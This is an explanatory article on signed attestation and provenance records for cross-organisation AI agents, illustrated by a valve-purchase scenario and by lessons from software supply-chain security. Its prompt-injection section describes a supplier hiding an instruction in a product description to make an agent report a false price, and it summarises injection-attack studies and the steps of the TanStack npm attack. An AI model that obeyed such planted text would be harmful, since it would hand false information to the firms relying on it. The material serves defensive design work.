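# Signed attestations and provenance records between AI agents: what a standard interface would need

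## What problem do signed records between AI agents solve?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, call tools or delegate work to other agents. Firms have begun to let their agents deal directly with other firms' agents, often with nobody watching when one agent makes a request and the other carries it out. Two protocols cover the most common cases. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another and send it a task, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Such protocols specify how messages travel, but they leave open who is responsible for what one side requested and the other side did, as Mih (2026) points out in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols.

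Signed records are an attempt to supply the missing evidence. Each record briefly describes one output, action or delegation, and the organisation responsible signs it with a cryptographic signature that outsiders can check. The cryptography is decades old and in daily use, but its application to agents is much less settled. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews the protocols, drafts and regulations that bear on agent identity and finds none that covers the whole lifecycle. It also finds no production-ready standard for tracing authority back through several agents to the person who first gave it. Mih's text is one individual's proposal and does not yet specify the format in which messages would be sent.

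### The valve purchase

Suppose firm A needs valves. Its purchasing agent asks a research agent at firm B to compare suppliers. B's agent queries a price tool run by firm C and answers that Supplier X charges 12.50 euros per valve. A's agent orders 400 valves for 5,000 euros, but the price turns out to be wrong.

Each of the three firms is a deployer, the organisation that runs an agent (or, in C's case, a tool) and is responsible for its signing keys. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that do not control or fully trust each other. There is one between A and B and another between B and C. A is a relying party because it must decide whether to act on information from B's agent. B is also a relying party because it must decide whether to act on information from C's tool.

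The false price could have arisen at almost any point. C's data may have been out of date. B's model may have misread a column or made the number up. Someone may have altered the answer in transit, or A's agent may have misquoted a correct answer. Who bears the loss depends on which of these happened, and each of the three firms would want to show something different.

A would want to show that B's agent sent "12.50" and that A's agent had permission to spend 5,000 euros. B would want to show that A commissioned the comparison and on what terms, that C's tool returned the figure, and that B passed it on unchanged. C would want to show what its tool returned, which might be a different price, or the same price with a condition ("for orders above 10,000 euros") that B's agent dropped. C may also care whether B had permission to query the tool at all.

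These wishes raise four questions: who released these exact bytes, who authorised each hand-over, what software ran, and whether the content was true. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) build a prototype to address the first two, which they regard as the questions an investigator has to answer after an incident. They deliberately exclude the truth of the content.

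### Digests, key pairs and signatures

A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from data of any length. Its own length is fixed, at 256 bits for the widely used function SHA-256. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the United States government's standard for signatures, requires that it be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. In practice, B's answer with "12.50" and the same answer with "12.60" have different digests, and nobody can construct an altered answer that matches the original's digest.

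The signature also needs a key pair, two mathematically related values. B keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Write $m$ for B's answer, $H$ for the hash function, and $sk_B$ and $pk_B$ for B's private and public keys. B computes

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_B, H(m))$$

and sends $m$ together with the signature $s$. A receives some message $m'$, hopefully the same one, computes its digest afresh and runs $\mathrm{Verify}(pk_B, H(m'), s)$. The check succeeds if $m'$ is identical to $m$ and $s$ came from B's private key. Otherwise it fails. (Some schemes take in the message itself instead of its digest. Liu and Yu use one of these, Ed25519, to sign a whole record in which the digest of the output is one field.)

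Signing an answer requires B's private key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. A can therefore give B's signed answer to an auditor or a court, who can repeat the check without trusting A. This makes it hard for B to disown the answer later, a property called non-repudiation.

A signature ties the answer to a key, but the key alone doesn't show who owns it. NIST gives the example that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message claiming to be the President of the United States. The key is usually connected to firm B by a certificate, which is a statement of whose key it is, signed by a trusted third party called a certification authority. Mih argues that a record can be no more trustworthy than this connection, and wants A to be able to check B's identity without relying on B's own infrastructure.

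The model should not hold B's private key, because it acts on text from outside and might follow instructions in that text about what to sign. In Liu and Yu's design, the signer is the runtime, the ordinary software around the model that passes its inputs and outputs. The runtime hashes each output as it leaves, fills in the fields of the record and signs it. Everyone therefore has to trust B's runtime to sign what it really released. If it signs something else, the signature still verifies but is little evidence of what B released.

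A signed statement of this kind, about an agent, an output or an action, is called an attestation. The price's provenance is the set of linked records that show where it came from and who handled it.

### Authentic and true

NIST's *Digital Signatures* page lists only two assurances that a signature gives: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. Neither assurance covers whether the information is true, so an answer about the price of valves can carry B's valid signature and still be false. Signatures therefore answer some of the four questions better than others.

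| Question | In the valve purchase | What a signature can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who released these exact bytes? | Did B send "12.50"? Did C? | This, provided that the key really is the firm's, nobody has stolen it, and the runtime signs faithfully |
| Who authorised each hand-over? | Did A commission B? Could B query C's tool? | This too, if the party that gave the authority signed the request; B's signature alone cannot show A's consent |
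| What software ran? | Which model and version produced B's answer? | Only that B made a claim about it; independent support needs remote attestation, hardware-backed evidence of what a machine has loaded |
| Was the content true? | Does Supplier X sell at 12.50 euros? | Nothing |

Signed records still help in the case in the last row, because signatures on both sides of a boundary narrow down where a falsehood came in. If C's signed reply to B reads "12.50", the number was already wrong when B received it. If the reply reads "15.20", the change happened inside B. Either way, the investigator can compare two signed texts without relying on either firm's account. The comparison cannot show whether C lied or merely had an old price list, so somebody has to ask Supplier X to find that out.

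### What connections, tokens and logs leave open

Firms already protect traffic between their systems with authentication, which establishes who a party is, and authorisation, which determines what that party may do. These tools do their jobs well, but problems arise when someone later needs evidence of what happened.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web connections, lets A confirm that it is talking to B's server and keeps others from reading or changing the traffic. But after the opening exchange, both ends protect their messages with secret keys that they share, so A could have produced any message that supposedly came from B. *PDFS* (2018), a paper on supplying web data to programs on a blockchain, explains that the designers of TLS did not aim for non-repudiation, and that neither side can prove to an outsider what the other sent. Such proof requires an additional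 protocol. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes one in which a notary helps operate the client's end of the connection, without seeing the plain text, and can then sign the data.

TLS also stops at the end of each connection. *HTTP Message Signatures*, an IETF standards-track specification by Backman, Richer and Sporny, notes that a request may pass through a gateway that decrypts it and opens a new connection behind, so TLS doesn't protect the message from end to end. The specification therefore has the sender sign chosen parts of the message itself. To cover the body, the sender puts its digest in a header and signs that. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the original caller is also invisible to anything past the first point where TLS ends. C's tool receives a connection from B, and C may not know that A exists.

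An access token is a credential that a service issues so that its holder can use specified functions. The common kind is a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012) explain in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that anyone who has a bearer token can use it, so a thief who copies B's token can query C's tool as B. Newer tokens require a fresh signature at each use, which deals with the theft but not with the valves. A token is issued before the work starts and records that B's agent may ask for prices. It need not contain anything about the price that C returned or the sentence that B's agent wrote. Otsuka and colleagues add that an MCP tool call has no verifiable link back to the consent or policy that justified it. Practice also often falls short of what the protocols allow. They cite a figure of 45.6% of organisations running their agents on shared API keys, and a key shared by several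 agents cannot show which of them acted.

B's log may show that C returned 12.50, and C's log may show 15.20. Each firm wrote its own log, can edit it and has an interest in what it contains, and the other firm never agreed to the contents. Mih calls the resulting dispute "my-log-versus-your-log". Business messaging systems have long exchanged signed delivery receipts, which A could use to prove that its request reached B, but these do not cover what B's agent then did. In Mih's proposal, A signs the request and its terms, B signs what it did or refused to do, and each acknowledges the other's statement. An acknowledgment confirms only receipt, so a party that disputes the contents has to put its objection in a further record.

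### Prompt injection

Prompt injection can make the result wrong even when all the identity checks work. An attacker places instructions in data that an agent reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this indirect when the instructions arrive through a web page, an email, a file or a tool's reply. Suppose a supplier hides a sentence in its product description telling any AI that compares valves to report Supplier X at 12.50 euros and leave out the rest. C's tool returns the description along with the prices, and B's agent reads it and follows the instruction.

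B's certificate and token are valid, A did commission the comparison, and B's runtime signs the answer correctly. None of this helps because, as Otsuka and colleagues explain, current mechanisms authenticate the container of an agent's identity, such as a token or certificate, but not the model, its instructions or its next action. Older security literature calls this pattern the confused deputy, a program with legitimate privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them.

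The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions, according to the trade site Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). The Centre thinks prompt injection may never have a fix as good as the one for SQL injection, the corresponding attack on databases. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately.

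*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack usually counted only if the agent's final reply also gave no hint of it. A would be in the same position, receiving a normal-looking answer with a price in it. The participants' task was easier than a real attacker's because they could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks rather than as real-world frequencies.

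In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) got a higher average rate, 19.6%, by planting attacks in the files and terminal output that agents encountered during longer computing tasks. The rates varied from 3.2% to 41.9% across 19 models ranging from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.4, and all came from one test set-up, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent in use today. Together, the two experiments support only the claim that the problem is still open.

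Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on scans of public web pages by Google and the security firm Forcepoint. Forcepoint found a page with a complete PayPal transaction written out for agents that can make payments, and Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

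A signature does not prevent any of this. As Liu and Yu point out, if an attacker steers the output, the runtime signs the attacker's output. But if C signed its reply and B kept a copy, an investigator can later find the planted sentence in the reply C signed and trace the false price back through B's answer to the product description it came from. B has to keep the text itself, because a digest can only be used to check a copy, not to recover the text.

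## What does software supply-chain security already offer?

Open-source developers faced firm A's problem years ago. A web application typically contains hundreds of packages by strangers, and when one contains malware, somebody has to work out how it got there. An attacker may have added the malware to the source code, tampered with the server that turns source into an installable package, or uploaded a fake release with a stolen password. Signed records help to tell these cases apart. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, introduced signed records in 2023, and PyPI, its Python counterpart, followed in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

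### From source to installation

TanStack Router is a JavaScript library that handles navigation in web applications. Its source code is public on GitHub. To release a new version, the maintainers start a workflow, a script that GitHub runs on its own servers. The script fetches the source, builds the package, tests it and uploads it to npm, where other developers can install it. Those developers can read the source, but they install the built package, so they need evidence that it was built from that source.

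The evidence starts with a small structure from in-toto, a framework for verifiable claims about how people produce software. The framework's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with three main parts. The subject lists one or more files by digest, the predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim. For TanStack, the subject is the package file and the predicate describes the build. Someone who scans the same file for vulnerabilities can issue another statement with the same subject and a different predicate type. Software that doesn't recognize that type can still check the signature and the digest.

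A verifier matches subjects only by digest, regardless of the file's name or type. If a statement gives digests from several hash functions, one match is enough, so producer and consumer must agree in advance which functions to accept. Otherwise a match under an obsolete function would count as much as one under SHA-256. Two firms that write their software separately could also disagree about whether a predicate is required. The specification lets an issuer omit the predicate if its type already expresses everything, but the documentation of in-toto's Go library on pkg.go.dev lists an error for a missing predicate.

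The statement then goes into an envelope. Two programs can write the same JSON data with different spacing or field order, and a signature over one version will not verify against the other. Liu and Yu put the fields in a fixed order before signing, but they say their prototype does not fully implement the published standard for this, so another firm's software might produce different bytes.

The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) avoids the problem. The signer signs the exact bytes of the statement and sends those bytes along, so the verifier never has to reconstruct them. The signature also covers the type of the payload. For a type $t$ and a payload $m$, the signer signs

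$$\mathrm{PAE}(t, m) = \texttt{DSSEv1} \,\Vert\, \mathrm{len}(t) \,\Vert\, t \,\Vert\, \mathrm{len}(m) \,\Vert\, m$$

with a space between the parts. The lengths fix where the type ends and the payload begins, so nobody can shift bytes from one to the other. Because the type is under the signature, an attacker cannot take bytes that a firm signed as an invoice, say, and present them as a provenance statement.

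SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what goes into the predicate for a build. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), SLSA provenance covers the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, environment variables and the digests of dependencies. SLSA also grades the platforms that run builds, since a record's reliability depends on the platform that produces it.

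| Build level | What the platform must do | What the consumer gains |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Produce provenance, possibly unsigned | Help in finding mistakes; forgery is easy |
| L2 | Run the build on a hosted service and sign the provenance | An outsider cannot forge provenance from a repository that he does not control |
| L3 | Also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of their reach | Hostile code in one build cannot forge the record or contaminate the next build |

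npm's built-in provenance reaches L2, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). At that level, consumers still have to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline. At L3 they trust the platform instead or, on GitHub's current route to L3, whoever controls a shared workflow that the developers must use.

Somebody still has to sign. Older systems gave each maintainer a long-lived key to look after. This went badly on PyPI, where neither the registry nor its users could verify many of the old signatures, as PyPI (2024) found on reviewing them. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. In TanStack's workflow the steps are these:

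1. The workflow generates a new key pair.
2. GitHub gives the workflow an identity token, a signed statement of which repository and workflow is running. The token uses OpenID Connect, the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons, so a person can sign in the same way.
3. Sigstore's certification authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that repository and workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
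4. The workflow signs the envelope, enters the signature in a public transparency log and discards the private key.

The log entry is evidence that the signature was made before the certificate expired, so a consumer can still check the signature years later. The consumer must also check that the certificate contains the expected identity, because anyone can get a valid Sigstore certificate for their own workflow.

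These tools cover one step, the build, but in-toto can also cover a whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a layout in advance, which lists the steps, the keys that may perform each one, and the files each may use and produce. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing the digests of its inputs and outputs. The verifier then checks that the right parties performed every step and that the files leaving one step are the files entering the next. If somebody swaps a file between testing and packaging, the digests won't match.

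### Model weights and media

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has applied the same parts to AI models. OpenSSF Model Signing, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, computes a digest of each file in a model, puts the digests into an in-toto statement and wraps the statement in a DSSE envelope. The publisher signs with Sigstore or its own key. Nvidia signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way. A firm that downloads one can check that its copy of the weights matches what Nvidia released, but the signature doesn't show the firm's customers which weights produced a particular answer.

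The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) specifies a manifest for photographs, video and audio. Version 2.2 of the specification came out in May 2025. A manifest contains assertions about a file, such as which camera or AI model made it and what an editor changed. A signed claim ties the assertions to the file by digest. When someone combines two photographs, the new manifest lists both as ingredients and refers to their manifests. Leica, Nikon and Sony have built C2PA signing into cameras, Adobe supports it in Photoshop, and OpenAI attaches manifests to images its models generate.

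A C2PA history resembles agents' work more than a software build does in one respect, because it grows as people edit and nobody has to plan it. But anyone can remove the manifest by taking a screenshot, which then looks like any other file without one. To protect itself against this kind of removal, agent A has to treat a missing signature from agent B as a failure.

### Who publishes provenance and who checks it

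Estimates of how many packages carry attestations vary widely with the packages sampled. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, examined the latest releases on npm, PyPI, Crates.io (for the language Rust) and RubyGems, and found attestations on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found them on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly drawn ones. But those samples include only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, which excluded most of the random pool. Both results can be right if mostly active projects sign their releases.

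More than 50,000 projects on PyPI use trusted publishing, in which a registered workflow uploads files under its own identity instead of a maintainer's credentials. PyPI (2025) reports that trusted publishing accounted for over 20% of file uploads in the past year. According to Sigstore, projects that combine it with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default, which probably explains much of the growth in attestations.

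PyPI verifies attestations at upload and rejects those that fail. On npm, developers who want to verify a downloaded package's provenance have to run a separate command, described in npm's *Viewing package provenance*. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative package manager, has offered an optional setting that refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn it on.

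The setting shows that strict rules can block legitimate releases. It blocked installation of the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of these failures occurred because a maintainer of semver, a package that many others depend on, had published a security fix for an older version by hand, which left it without provenance. More than a third of the repositories that use the setting have added exceptions to it.

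In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked AI coding assistants to install copies of six research-software projects whose evidence of origin was valid, forged, conflicting or missing. The assistants opened some of this evidence before installing in 9 of 1,920 trials, and never ran a command to verify any of it. Shan scored the trials from system logs rather than from the assistants' own reports.

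The study has limits. It is a single author's preprint, a small open-weight model accounts for 1,200 of the trials, and the assistants were asked to install the software but not to check it first. However, in a smaller supplement with frontier models, the most capable model cost about a dollar per trial and verified nothing. Shan concludes that the program around the model has to do the verification. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 release and test automation files that coding agents had edited in real projects and found that only 23 mentioned a signature verifier. The agents had not removed or disabled verification in any of these files, so they were not the reason for its absence.

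### Malicious releases with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The provenance on these packages was cryptographically valid and contained the correct repository, workflow and branch.

According to SLSA's account, the attacker opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code that anyone may submit. A misconfigured TanStack workflow ran the proposed code with the repository's own privileges, and that code planted files in a cache used by the release workflow. When the release workflow next ran, the attacker's code read its identity token from the server's memory and used the token to get a certificate from Fulcio and publish to npm. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages. Grafana Labs'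 *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes one downstream case, in which the attackers got into the company's GitHub environment but not into its customers' production systems.

The signed record correctly identified the pipeline but did not show that someone else's code was running inside it. Even a consumer who insisted on the expected builder, repository and workflow would have accepted the packages. The best clue, which was outside the record, was that the workflow runs that published the malware had ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert on this would have caught the attack within minutes.

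Several reports described the packages as carrying valid Build L3 attestations. SLSA disputes this, arguing that npm's provenance reaches only L2 and that the attack broke all three of the isolation rules that L3 adds. SLSA has an interest in defending its levels, but the argument looks sound for this attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports that in the next attack, on 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to push malicious changes past code review. The normal workflows then built those changes into at least 32 packages, again with valid provenance. Even a perfectly isolated platform would have built that malware, because it was already in the source code. For this kind of attack, SLSA has a separate set of source attestations, which record whether a change went through review.

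*Kettle* (2026) proposes backing build records with hardware evidence so that consumers don't have to take the provider's word for them. This approach, too, would confirm what ran but not that the source was harmless.

Santos-Grueiro's survey of npm malware advisories suggests that these were not isolated incidents. It found that attackers had published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers. pnpm's rule would have flagged none of those. It would have flagged at most 12% of all 4,229 malicious versions in the survey, largely because most of the attacked packages had no earlier provenance to compare with.

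Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 41 malicious releases from attacks that used stolen credentials. A rule against installing anything less than a day old would have blocked 36 of them, while pnpm's rule would have blocked 17. The comparison somewhat favors waiting, since it can only include attacks that somebody discovered.

### Testing the analogy on the valves

Suppose firm B adopts these tools for its agent's answers. B's runtime computes the digest of the answer "12.50 euros" and puts it in the subject of an in-toto statement. It describes the task in the predicate, wraps the statement in a DSSE envelope and signs with a short-lived certificate for B. A can check all of this with existing libraries. The check also works if the answer has passed through gateways, because the evidence travels with the answer. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) makes the same point about packages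 from mirrors and proxies. A and B would still have to agree on a predicate type for agents' answers, but they wouldn't need new cryptography.

A would also have to decide which identity to expect. A Sigstore certificate for a workflow includes the branch or tag of the source code. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever any part of this identity changes, and it flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two such signed releases. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the figure to 13.9%. If B's certificates included the agent's version number, A would probably get a false alarm with every update, so the version fits better in the record.

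The TanStack attackers had no long-lived key to steal, but they ran code in a place from which they could reach the signing identity. B's agent may well run code and open files from outside as part of its work, so keeping the key away from the model is not enough. Nothing the agent can execute should be able to reach the key or request a certificate. On A's side, Shan's results are a reason to have the runtime check B's signature before the model sees the answer.

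An in-toto layout lists the steps in advance, so it does not work for agents. TanStack's maintainers know that a release consists of building, testing and uploading, but A knows only that it wants a comparison of valve suppliers. B's agent decides only during the work to query C's tool, and tomorrow it may query a different one. Liu and Yu make the same point about agents in general, that deployers create delegations on demand without a graph declared beforehand. A can sign limits in advance, such as a budget or a list of acceptable data providers, but evidence of the actual route has to come from records that the parties make at each hand-over.

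A also cannot repeat the work to check B's record. With software, an independent party can in principle rebuild a package from the same source and compare the two files, but this is hard in practice. Solarin and colleagues tried it on 34,005 packages. Among packages without provenance, between 52.9% and 87.4% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry, even after they discounted harmless differences such as timestamps. Many other rebuilds produced nothing to compare. For npm packages without provenance, 50.9% produced something to compare and 52.9% of those matched, or about 27% overall. The most common reason for a mismatch was that the rebuild used different versions of the build tools or dependencies.

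An agent's answer is harder to check by rerunning the work because, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, a model can produce different outputs from the same weights and inputs. If A reran B's comparison and got a different output, the difference would prove nothing, and C's prices might also have changed in the meantime. A could ask another firm to compare the same suppliers, which would test the price but not whether B had reported its process truthfully.

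Waiting to install a new release also has no real counterpart between agents. Delay protects package users because everyone receives the same file and somebody usually finds the malware within hours. B's answer goes only to A, so no other recipient can find a problem first, and A's agent may place the order seconds later.

Software builds and B's agent differ most in how they handle inputs. Build L3 requires that nothing outside can influence a build except through declared parameters, whereas B's agent is useful because outside text influences what it writes. An ordinary program's behaviour also depends on its inputs, but a programmer can read the code to see how. If B's agent reads a sentence planted by a supplier and reports 12.50 euros, every file on B's server is unchanged and the signature on the model's weights still verifies. A clean security scan of a package remains informative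 for anyone who later uses the same file, but a test that B's agent passed last month is much weaker evidence about the answer it gives today.

SLSA's list of dependency digests is a model for a partial remedy. B's runtime could record a digest of each text B read for this task, including C's reply. An investigator could then match B's saved copies to this answer.

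## What must a signed record contain?

Suppose B's runtime signs only the digest of its answer, "Supplier X charges 12.50 euros per valve." A can confirm that B released those words. But anyone with a copy of the signed answer can present it as the answer to a different question, resend it next month after the price has changed, or pass it to a firm that B never meant it for. The record needs more fields, most of which are there to prevent a specific misuse.

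No standard specifies which fields a signed record must contain. The record below combines fields from Mih's proposal and several other Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless the author renews them.

### The fields of B's record

The output digest ties the record to the exact bytes of B's answer, so nobody can attach B's signature to a different answer, such as "12.60". The request digest ties the record to the exact question. Without it, a dishonest go-between could deliver B's true answer about brass valves as the reply to A's question about steel ones.

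Recording a digest instead of the text keeps the text private only if it is hard to guess. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, warns that an attacker can hash likely candidates until one matches. If B always phrases its answers the same way, an outsider who knows the supplier can test every price up to 100 euros in at most 10,000 attempts. B could mix a secret key into the hash to prevent this, but an auditor would then need the key to recompute it.

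As in DSSE, the type keeps anyone from passing off B's signed query to C ("Supplier X, 12.50 euros?") as B's answer to A. The version number determines which rules A applies. In Chueayen's format it also fixes the signature algorithm, so an attacker can't make A's software use a weaker one. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) instead puts the algorithm's name beside the signature, outside the signed part. A can still prevent a switch to a weaker algorithm by storing the permitted algorithm with each key it trusts and ignoring any other.

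A uses the issuer and key identifier to find the right key among those it trusts. Enclosing the key in the record would be more convenient, but an attacker could then sign a false answer with a new key pair and enclose the matching public key. Farley prohibits verifiers from accepting an enclosed key unless a separate trusted source confirms it, and added this rule after a public stress test exposed the gap in an earlier version. Chueayen's records enclose the public key, but the verifier has to compare it with a copy obtained elsewhere.

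The record should also name its intended recipient. If B finds a special price for firm D and the record names D, nobody can forward the record to A as an offer to A. Mih applies this rule to requests, which count only against the firm they name, and the rule works equally well for answers.

B states when it issued the record and when the record expires, which stops an outsider from using an old price months later. B can still backdate the record, because it sets its own clock. As Chueayen points out, the signature shows that B signed a particular time value, not that B signed at that time. Only an outside party, such as a timestamping service, can help with backdating.

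Someone can still resend, or replay, a genuine record in the minutes or hours before it expires. The remedy is a nonce, a value used once. A sends a fresh random value with its request, B copies it into the record, and A accepts each value only once. Neither Farley's format nor the one proposed in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) includes a nonce, though issuers may add one to Farley's. Farley recommends rejecting records more than 24 hours old by default. Under that rule alone, a price from the morning would remain usable all day. xkumakichi also recommends a time window, along with rejecting any signature that has already been received, but that second check fails if the replay goes to a server that never received the original.

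The record also needs fields that show how B reached its answer. The parent reference contains the digest of C's signed reply, so that B cannot substitute a more convenient reply after a dispute begins. The next section covers how the parties secure such links across several firms. The authority field identifies the permission under which B acted. Without it, B could run up charges at C's tool for a task that nobody ordered and later cite a broad, unrelated permission. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) note in *Agent Auditing Architecture* that an agent's permissions change while it works, through its own decisions, its sub-agents and the people it deals with. The record must therefore cite the particular grant that B relied on for this task, because a reference to B's contract with A would be too vague.

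The policy reference is a digest of the rules that B's runtime applied, such as "quote only from approved suppliers". Without it, B could secretly change the rules afterwards and claim to have followed the new ones. Mih therefore requires the digest, along with a result for every rule: pass, fail or not evaluated. If a rule was not evaluated, the record must give a reason. An investigator who has the rules can then see if B left out a check that failed. Farley makes the digest optional, but *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026), which builds on Farley's format, requires it.

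The last decision is how much one signature should cover. Each of xkumakichi's records covers one tool call. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) puts a whole session into one record, including its messages, tool calls and, where available, the model's reasoning. A session record preserves the context of each message, but B is unlikely to want to send A everything its agent read and wrote. For the valve purchase, a sensible middle size is a turn, meaning one request and the reply to it. The turn's record can refer to the records of the tool calls behind it as parents.

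With all these fields, B's record looks like this:

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "type": "agent-output",
  "covers": "turn",
  "issuer": "firm-b.example",
  "key_id": "b-2026-10",
  "recipient": "firm-a.example",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T14:05:12Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T14:35:12Z",
  "nonce": "q8Zk3vT1mXw0",
  "request_digest": "sha256:4be1...",
  "output_digest": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "parents": ["sha256:c07d..."],
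  "authority": "sha256:51aa...",
  "policy_digest": "sha256:e830..."
}
```

The digests are shortened here and would each have 64 hexadecimal characters in full. The signature is sent alongside the record in an envelope, and the answer is sent with both.

### Fields outside the signature

B's signature covers every field in this example. Several drafts leave something unsigned that a verifier could easily rely on.

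xkumakichi's format has an optional field for the kind of tool, which neither party signs. The draft warns readers not to trust the field without other evidence. An appendix nevertheless suggests that payment systems use it to decide which records need extra protection in an outside ledger. An attacker who wanted to avoid the ledger could simply delete the label.

Birkholz and colleagues place a summary of the session in an unsigned header, so that software can read the vendor, the start time and a digest of the contents without unpacking everything. Anyone who alters the contents can update that digest to match, so only software that checks the signature will detect the change.

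*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) leaves a wider gap. Stone proposes an archive of an agent's session in which the hash of each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and a signature covers the result. Stone deliberately leaves the inputs and outputs of each action out of the hashes, so that firms can redact inputs and shorten outputs without breaking the chain. But B could then change C's reply in its own log from 15.20 to 12.50 and everything would still verify, even though Stone promises in the draft's summary that each action is "accounted for and unmodified". The signature is also optional, and without one, B could rewrite the entire log and recompute every hash.

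### One byte form for equivalent data

A hash function processes bytes regardless of what they mean, so {"price":12.50} and {"price":12.5} have unrelated digests even though they contain the same price. Software routinely reads JSON into memory and writes it out again, which may drop the zero. B's signature would then fail verification although nobody had tampered with anything.

Canonicalisation converts all equivalent versions of some data into the same sequence of bytes. The usual choice for JSON is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS, RFC 8785), which sorts the field names and removes the spaces between elements, among other things. B converts the record to this form and signs it, and A converts whatever arrives to the same form before checking the signature. Any number of programs can then reorder the record's fields or change its spacing along the way without invalidating the signature.

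The difficulty is getting two independently written programs to agree on every detail. Chueayen's draft is instructive here because it spells out its own rules:

- A whole number has no decimal point. Any other number takes the shortest decimal form that stands for the same stored value, so 12.50 and 12.5 both become 12.5.
- Issuers have to round very small numbers and avoid very large ones, because common software writes them differently.
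- A supplier's name such as "Müller" keeps its ü as a literal character. Widely used JSON software disagrees by default on whether to replace it with an escape code.
- A record that contains the same field name twice is invalid. Given {"price":15.20,"price":12.50}, some programs would read the first price and some the second, so A and an auditor could see different offers under one valid signature.

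Chueayen's rules resemble JCS but do not adopt its treatment of numbers, so a verifier written for one cannot safely process records made under the other. A specification that uses JCS can still be ambiguous. In the April version of Farley's draft, the section on signing requires the issuer to sign the canonical text, but a later clarification requires the signature to cover the SHA-256 digest of that text. Programs that follow different passages would reject each other's records. xkumakichi warns that a successful call has an empty string in the failure-type field, and that a verifier that substitutes null will reject a genuine record.

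The alternative is to send the exact signed bytes, as DSSE does, so the two firms' software does not have to write numbers the same way. But the record then travels as an encoded block that people cannot easily read, and everyone who stores it must keep it unchanged.

COSE, a signing format for compact binary data, works in much the same way. It uses CBOR, a binary counterpart to JSON. In the variant that Birkholz and colleagues use, an envelope has four parts: a protected header, an unprotected header, the contents as a block of bytes, and a signature over the protected header and the contents. The signer may leave the contents out of the envelope and send them separately. The protected header names the algorithm, so the signature covers the choice of algorithm, unlike in Farley's envelope. COSE also suits the transparency services specified by the IETF. Its drawback for developers used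 to web software is that they can't read a record in a text editor.

Signing exact bytes is the safer choice for B's record, whether in DSSE or COSE. But canonicalisation is still necessary, because two parties sometimes need to compute the same digest without exchanging any bytes first. Farley defines an optional field for this, a digest of the agent, the type of action, the permissions it needs and the time. Two separate control systems judging the same action will produce the same value, and an auditor can match their records, provided that both systems write the data identically and use the same timestamp to the last digit. Mih's draft depends on digests throughout and does not yet define its message format, but it requires any later version to use JCS. Mih worries that two firms could derive different digests from what they both regard as the same terms, and then argue over which terms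 they had signed.

Firms can avoid part of the problem by keeping fractional numbers out of signed fields. They can write an amount as a string, "12.50", which no program will shorten, or as a whole number of cents, 1250.

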